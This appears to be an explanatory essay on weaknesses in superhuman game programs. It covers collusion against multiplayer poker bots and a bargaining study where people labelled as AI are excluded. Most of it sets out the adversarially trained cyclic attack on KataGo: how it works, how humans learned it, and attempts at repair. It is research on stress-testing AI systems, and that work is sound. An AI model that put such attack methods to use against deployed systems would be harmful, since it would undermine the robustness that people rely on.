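A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing only their own. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy and alternates seats can't lose on average, whatever the opponent does. Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of this perfect play.

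The guarantee holds no matter who chooses the opponent's moves. A committee of any size can consider many plans, but it must play one of them or pick among them at random. If the equilibrium strategy averages at least zero against each plan, it also averages at least zero against any random mixture of them. Better advice can reduce the committee's average losses, but it can't make the committee win on average.

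Libratus only approximated an equilibrium because no-limit hold'em is too large to solve exactly, as its creators explain in *Science AMA Series* (2017), a question session they held on Reddit as No-Limit-AI. The professionals could therefore hope to win only by finding errors in the approximation, and the most they could have won per hand, on average, was Libratus's exploitability. In limit hold'em, a simpler game with fixed bet sizes, computers have come so close to an exact solution that there are almost no errors left to find.

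A rough approximation of the game can leave a program with large weaknesses. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) gives results for Hyperborean, a strong 2014 program that, like Claudico, relied on a simplified game. An attacking program won between 721 and 4,675 mbb per hand from it, depending on which bets the attacker considered at each stage. In three of the four tests, Hyperborean would have lost less by folding every hand. The four professionals won far less from Claudico, 92 mbb per hand, which suggests that people may find only a small part of such a program's weaknesses, though the two programs were not the same.

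Dota 2 and StarCraft II are also contests between two sides, so the same guarantee would protect a program that played an equilibrium strategy. In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, Brown and Sandholm note that people learned to beat the programs for those games as they gained experience, perhaps because the programs' training methods don't reliably lead to an equilibrium.

### What changes with a third player

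Suppose three people each choose heads or tails. If one chooses differently from the other two, that person pays 1 to each of the others. If all three match, nobody pays.

If everyone chooses independently at random, each player has a one in four chance of being the odd one out and losing 2. He has a one in two chance that somebody else is the odd one out, which earns him 1. The remaining quarter of the time, all three match. His average is

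¼ × (−2) + ½ × 1 + ¼ × 0 = 0

Random play by all three players is an equilibrium, so no player can do better by changing strategy alone. Against two random opponents, every strategy averages zero, including always choosing heads.

Now suppose two of the players secretly agree always to match. The third, still choosing at random, differs from them half the time and loses 2 points when he does, so on average he loses 1 point per round and each colluder gains half a point. Over a thousand rounds, he can expect to lose about 1,000 points, even if the colluders have no skill.

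If the colluders always chose heads, he would soon notice and protect himself by choosing heads too. But they can agree beforehand on a secret random list of heads and tails. He then has an even chance of being the odd one out, however well he plays. His equilibrium strategy protected him against either opponent changing plans alone, but not against both changing together.

In a game with three or more players, a program can play its part in an equilibrium perfectly and still do badly, even if nobody colludes. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with a game in which each player chooses a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If each player computes a different one and takes his place in it, they will probably not end up evenly spaced.

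### Five professionals who were not a team

Pluribus, Brown and Sandholm's program for six-player no-limit hold'em, had no such guarantee when it faced professionals in 2019. It had learned by self-play and, like Libratus, made new calculations during each hand, but the program stayed fixed, with no overnight repairs. In the main test, it played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time, drawn from a group of 13.

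Pluribus won an average of 48 mbb per hand, with a standard error of 25 after a statistical correction for luck (p = 0.028). In a second test, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands alone against five copies of the program, which won by 32 mbb per hand with a standard error of 15. The copies could not collude against the human because none of them knew who was in the other seats.

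The five humans in the main test could see which player was Pluribus, but they had little chance to work together against it. According to Brown and Sandholm's supplement to *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019), the researchers asked them not to collude intentionally, which poker's rules also forbid. They also asked the players not to mention the experiment to anyone during it, and gave them aliases to hide their identities from one another. The players therefore could not meet in the evenings as Libratus's opponents had. They were paid according to their individual results, so a chip won from another human was worth as much as one won from Pluribus.

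Brown and Sandholm take Pluribus's steady results as a sign that the humans could not find weaknesses to exploit. This is fairly weak evidence, since each professional played only about 3,850 hands on average and had nobody to discuss the program's play with. The test was meant to show whether Pluribus was better than its opponents at poker under the normal rules, and it probably was.

Collusion could have changed the result. If all five humans had shown one another their cards, each would have known ten cards instead of two, reducing the number of hands Pluribus could hold from 1,225 to 861 before anyone bet. They could also have folded all but their best hand against the program. To wipe out its profit, they would have had to gain a total of 48 mbb per hand, or less than 10 each, which is small compared with the 250 a player loses by folding every hand. They would probably have managed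 it, and since Pluribus didn't adapt, they could have repeated whatever worked.

### Do people side with each other against a program?

Apparently no published experiment has tested deliberate collusion by people against a superhuman program in a game with several players. *Cooperate to Compete* (2026) tested the reverse: in 82 games of conquest and negotiation, one person faced three players run by language models.

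The nearest evidence comes from a bargaining game played only by people. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) put 2,234 people into groups of three. In each of ten rounds, a group had up to two minutes to divide 12 points, and any two players could agree on a split and leave the third with nothing. The screen labelled each opponent "Human" or "AI", and players could not see their own labels.

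When players labelled Human faced one opponent labelled Human and one labelled AI, and made a deal with only one of them, the deal was with the Human 62.9 percent of the time. In mixed groups, players labelled AI earned about 18 percent less than those labelled Human. Being left out of deals accounted for 29 percent of this gap, and getting smaller shares when included accounted for the other 71 percent. Human players facing one opponent of each kind also made lower opening offers to the AI, averaging 2.4 points compared with 3.3 for the Human.

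So a program at a table with several people might face a mild form of coalition even if nobody has agreed to collude. It is unclear whether that would be enough to beat a superhuman program. The supposed AIs in this experiment were ordinary people with no special skill at bargaining. A better negotiator might have won back some of the loss by playing the two humans off against each other, but even a perfect one would get nothing if both humans always refused to make a deal.

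## The cyclic attack on Go programs: a weakness found by machine and used by people

David Wu released KataGo, a superhuman Go program, in 2019. Anyone can download it, play it as often as they like and post the games, so human players had almost everything they needed to find a weakness. Professionals and enthusiasts played against it and learned from it for three years, apparently without finding a reliable way to beat it. In 2022 another program found one, and people then learned the method from its games.

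### How a ring gets captured

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the 361 points of a grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player who fills an opposing group's last liberty captures the group and removes its stones. A group that encloses two separate empty points (eyes) is safe, because the opponent can't fill both at once. Players call a doomed group dead, and usually leave it on the board instead of spending moves to capture it. At the end, the player who controls more of the board wins.

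Wang and colleagues describe a typical game in which KataGo played Black. The attacking program's first moves were so poor that KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90 percent before move 10. On move 20 the attacker began building a small group in one quarter of the board that looked dead by normal standards. KataGo surrounded it, and the surrounding stones joined into a ring.

From move 74, the attacker spent more than a hundred moves building a wall around the outside of the ring. The ring then had enemy stones on both sides and was running out of liberties. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move that some people would find after a few months of playing Go. It played elsewhere and lost the ring, which was large enough to decide the game.

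In most such games, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 99 percent until shortly before the capture, often until one move before.

### Why KataGo misjudges the ring

luigi, in *Ars Technica article about go*, a forum thread, quotes Wu's explanation. KataGo's neural network has probably learned a shortcut for judging whether a group is safe. The shortcut roughly amounts to starting somewhere on the group, walking along it in every direction, and adding up the liberties and eyes until the group ends. A ring has no end, so the walk keeps going round and counts the same liberties again and again.

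Suppose KataGo's ring has six liberties and the attacker's group inside it has eight. The attacker needs six moves to capture the ring and KataGo needs eight to capture the inner group, so KataGo is losing the race. If the network counts each of the ring's liberties twice, it gets twelve and evaluates the ring as safe.

Wu estimates that the shortcut works in more than 99.9 percent of natural positions. Where it is wrong in principle, the group often survives anyway, so self-play provides little training signal for a better method.

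Tests by Wang and colleagues support part of this explanation. They compared pairs of positions that differed by only a stone or two, one with a complete ring and the other with a gap in the ring. The best move and the safety of every group were the same in both, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two very differently, so the ring shape itself seems to cause the error. The tests don't show whether the network counts liberties several times, and Wu called his own account an oversimplification.

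### Training a program to beat KataGo

Wang and colleagues trained their attacker much as KataGo was trained, except that it played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict the replies. The researchers could run that network on any position, as anyone with a downloaded copy can, but they didn't examine its weights.

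The attacker started with a random network, which would have lost almost every game against KataGo at full strength. So the researchers first matched it against weak versions from early in KataGo's training, and moved to a stronger one whenever the attacker won more than half of its games. Once the attacker could beat the latest version playing without search, they gradually raised KataGo's search to 131,072 positions per move.

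Their first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early, a method unrelated to rings. A game of Go ends when both players pass. KataGo passed while stray enemy stones still stood in its territory, and under the computer scoring rules it had trained with, that territory didn't count. The attacker won 99.9 percent of its games when KataGo played without search. Some Go players dismissed the result as a quirk of the rules, according to *How to Beat Superhuman AIs* (2023), a post on the community site MetaFilter.

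The researchers then barred KataGo from passing early, and the first attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games. They trained a second attacker against this patched copy. At first it won mostly by surrounding large groups that were short of liberties, but about halfway through training it switched to capturing ring-shaped groups. KataGo could avoid most of these captures if it searched ahead. Late in training, the attacker learned to set up rings that KataGo had to rescue several moves in advance, and it began to win even when KataGo searched ahead.

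The second attacker played about a million training games, compared with KataGo's 57 million, and used just under 14 percent as much computing power. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) later raised the estimate of the computing power used to train KataGo, which lowers the share to about 10 percent.

| Positions KataGo examined per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
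|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The first two rows are from games against the patched copy. Against the ordinary version at 4,096 positions, the attacker won 97.3 percent of games. The last two rows are less certain because each is based on only 50 games, so the true figure at ten million positions could easily be from 58 to 84 percent.

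More search clearly helps KataGo, but not enough to protect it from the attack. KataGo is superhuman when it examines a few hundred positions per move, and examining ten million takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer. Wang and colleagues let it examine a billion continuations in each of five positions from games that the attacker had won, and it still chose a losing move every time.

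By the Elo formula, a 95.7 percent win rate puts the attacker about 540 points above a program that is more than 600 points above the best human. But the attacker plays like a beginner against people. One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points. On the online server KGS, where it played more than 2,300 games against the public in a month, its rank was around 17 kyu, also novice level. Its search still modeled opponents' replies as KataGo's, but Wang and colleagues doubt that this caused many of its losses. People can capture the inner group before they lose the ring.

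### Pelrine's games

Kellin Pelrine, the research team's Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then tried the method without computer help. Pelrine first played JBXKata005, a customized KataGo run by someone outside the team and the strongest program available on KGS. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games.

Pelrine also won after giving JBXKata005 head starts of three, five and nine stones. A professional with a nine-stone head start would practically never lose to any opponent.

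*Human games*, a web page with records of these matches, lists wins against KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each program examined 100,000 positions per move. Pelrine also won six of nine games against Leela Zero when it examined 4,096 positions per move.

In the game against KataGo at 100,000 positions, Pelrine had the inner group in place by move 36 and had surrounded KataGo's ring by move 122. He then had to make the capture certain before KataGo reacted, while holding enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. KataGo resigned after move 210.

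Pelrine was much better than the attacking program at using the method against other opponents. Without further training, the attacker won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, another superhuman program. Its search still predicted KataGo's replies, but these opponents often played different moves. Pelrine knew the purpose of each step and could adjust to an unexpected reply. The comparison is not exact, because Leela Zero examined up to 40,000 positions per move in its games against the attacker.

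Other people have since used rings to beat KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, Sai and Fine Art.

### How the method spread

Some players had tried the method before Pelrine's results became widely known in February 2023. In *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, a thread on the Online Go Server forum, people studied the attacker's games and summarized the method briefly. A player surrounds KataGo's ring from inside and outside, and KataGo does not try to defend it. They found it harder to explain how to get KataGo to build the ring in the first place.

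One participant captured a large group in this way but lost the game anyway because they paid too little attention to the rest of the board. Another then reported a win against a KataGo bot that examined 50 positions per move. *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* (2023), a thread on a different forum, mentions a successful attempt by an ordinary club player ranked 5 kyu, probably the same person. Wang and colleagues estimate that a recent KataGo network at 50 positions per move is not yet superhuman but is already as good as a strong professional.

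The method soon reached people who had not followed the research. A participant in *Potential rank inflation on OGS* noticed players using it on "Foxy", apparently the server FoxGo. In April 2023 Nick Sibicky, a popular Go teacher on YouTube, demonstrated it in a video.

The cyclic attack seems to have spread more easily than the split-pushing that beat OpenAI Five, partly because a Go player can replay a complete game record move by move and practise against the same copy of KataGo for months. Nobody seems to have counted how many people have won with it, and it is unclear how many players weaker than Pelrine could do so when KataGo searches enough to play at a superhuman level.

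### Had people found the weakness earlier?

Wu and others had known for some years that Go programs misjudge rings. They had noticed this in positions Go players call two-headed dragons, where a group survives because it loops back on itself. Wu tested ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero on such positions about two years before the attack, and both did badly.

But nobody is known to have used this weakness to win consistently. Large rings are so rare in professional games that Wu had trouble finding enough examples to train on. Knowing that a program would misjudge a large ring was also of little use without a way to make the program build one. Wang and colleagues learned of the problem only after training their attacker.

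Human players had found several other faults, which Wang and colleagues list in an appendix that draws largely on discussions with Wu. The best known involves ladders, a tactic beginners often learn first. One player chases a group diagonally across the board, and each side has only one sensible move each turn. Whether the group escapes depends on stones at the far end, perhaps dozens of moves away. Programs often got this wrong, and a participant in the OGS thread mentioned specialists who could force Leela Zero into ladders. Wu solved the problem in KataGo with separate, hand-written code that works out ladders.

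Programs also misplayed some complicated openings, so Wu added many variations of these to KataGo's training. Opponents occasionally won by copying a program's moves in mirror image.

The cyclic attack takes well over a hundred moves, many of which look bad, whereas a player can test a ladder or an opening within a few dozen. Someone who happened to play the first half of it would have been far behind, with no sign that it was working. Checking the game with KataGo would probably have discouraged them further, since KataGo's estimate of its own winning chances stays near 99 percent almost until the capture.

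The attacking program could find the plan because it played a million games, started against weak opponents, and had no built-in standard of good play. But it needed some human help, since it began using rings only after the researchers had blocked the passing trick.

People had found the misjudgement, but it took a machine search to find how to cause it from an empty board. People then turned those games into a plan they could explain to one another and use against programs that the machine hardly ever beat.

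### Attempts to repair KataGo

Wu began the first repair in December 2022. He spent several hours preparing positions with rings, and KataGo then started about 0.08 percent of its training games from them. Online players later found other kinds of rings that KataGo misjudged. Wu added those too, which raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The players' discoveries helped KataGo's developer, just as the professionals' discoveries had helped the developers of Libratus.

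The repair worked well against the original attacker, which by May 2023 won none of 400 games against a new KataGo network that examined 1,600 positions per move. But Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against that network, using about half as much computing power as before, and it won 47 percent of 400 games even when the network examined 4,096 positions per move. It still captured rings, but in a slightly different way. In one game, the ring was in the middle of one side instead of in a corner.

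Tseng and colleagues attacked later KataGo networks and tried two more thorough repairs. In the first, they trained the 2022 version of KataGo and an attacker in turn for nine rounds. In each round KataGo learned to beat the latest attacker, and the attacker then learned to beat the repaired KataGo.

For the second, Tseng and colleagues replaced the type of neural network. KataGo's usual network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, which might explain why it evaluates a large ring incorrectly. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly. They trained a new Go program with one from scratch, and it reached roughly the level of a top professional.

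The table shows how often newly trained attackers won against each program, by the number of positions that the program examined per move.

| Repair | Program attacked | Attacker's wins at 4,096 | Attacker's wins at 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions | KataGo, May 2023 | 47% | |
| Added positions | KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% |
| Added positions | KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Final repaired version | 59% | 42% |
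| Vision transformer | New program | | 78% |

The researchers trained a different attacker for each network, so the rising figures for KataGo don't mean that the repairs made it weaker. All the attackers won by capturing rings. Training those in the first four rows took between 9 and 26 percent of the computing power used to train their targets, including what was used for the earlier attackers they built on.

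The last row is weaker evidence that attacks take little computing power. Tseng and colleagues trained the transformer program only briefly, and adapting the original attacker to beat it took about 70 percent as much computing power as training the program did.

After the nine rounds of training, the final version lost only a few percent of its games against the attackers it had trained with. Two attackers that it had not trained with won 81 and 91 percent of their games against it when it examined 512 positions per move, but only 4 and 5 percent when it examined 4,096. The final version was about 107 rating points weaker than the original in normal play, though still superhuman.

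Changing the network to a transformer did not fully remove the weakness. The original attacker, which had not trained against the transformer program, still won 2.5 percent of its games when that program searched 512 positions per move. In one position on an 11×11 board, Black was winning, but the transformer program gave White an average winning chance of 80 percent. When the researchers changed a single stone to break the ring, the estimate dropped to 2 percent.

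KataGo's usual network design is therefore not the only cause of the error. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program plays only against opponents that misjudge rings in the same way. They don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better. They also mention another group's hybrid of the two designs, which handled rings better than KataGo's usual design but still made mistakes.

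One attacker found a new way to beat the KataGo network of December 2023, by getting it to give up two stones in a position where it needed to capture one in return. A rule against repeating an earlier board position then prevented that capture, so an attacking group that had seemed dead survived. This attacker won 91 percent of its games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but did far worse when KataGo searched more.

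### Can people still do it?

Pelrine also tried to copy the newer attacks without computer help. One ring attack on the December 2023 network was so intricate that Pelrine needed more than twenty attempts to win once when the program examined 512 positions per move. A simpler method, with a larger ring, succeeded on the third attempt at 4,096 positions. The transformer program was the easiest to beat, even though it examined 65,536. The two-stone trick worked for Pelrine only when KataGo didn't search at all, and failed at 256 and 512 positions.

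A year of repairs had therefore made the method harder for an expert to use, but not impossible. It had probably become much less useful to ordinary players, who would have needed to find out which kinds of ring still worked.

Nobody appears to have published a newly trained attack on any KataGo network newer than May 2024's. Wu had added positions from two of the newer attackers to KataGo's training that February, but the May network still lost most of its games to the next attacker. Today's networks have trained for more than two years since then, so a method from a 2023 video may well fail against them. They could still be vulnerable to a new attacker, since the 2023 networks also beat the original attacker easily until researchers retrained it.

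KataGo's latest major release supports transformers, which play better for the same computing power. Tseng and colleagues' experiment gives little reason to expect that switching to transformers alone will fix the weakness to the cyclic attack.

It is still unknown whether KataGo can ever be completely repaired. A participant in *Potential rank inflation on OGS* pointed out early on that each attack had exploited a recognizable idea, such as passing or rings, so KataGo might learn these one by one until no obvious ones were left. Tseng and colleagues found some support for this, because KataGo needed relatively little computing power to learn to beat any one attacker. Over their nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing power as training KataGo to beat them. If somebody found a faster way to produce many different attackers, KataGo could learn from far more of them.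 But nine rounds were not enough to teach it about rings in general, which a novice can learn from a short explanation.

People can also still beat KataGo through ordinary good play if they get a head start. In 2026 the South Korean champion Shin Jin-seo received two extra stones and won two games out of three, apparently without using the cyclic attack. In 2023 Pelrine had beaten a version of KataGo after giving it nine extra stones.
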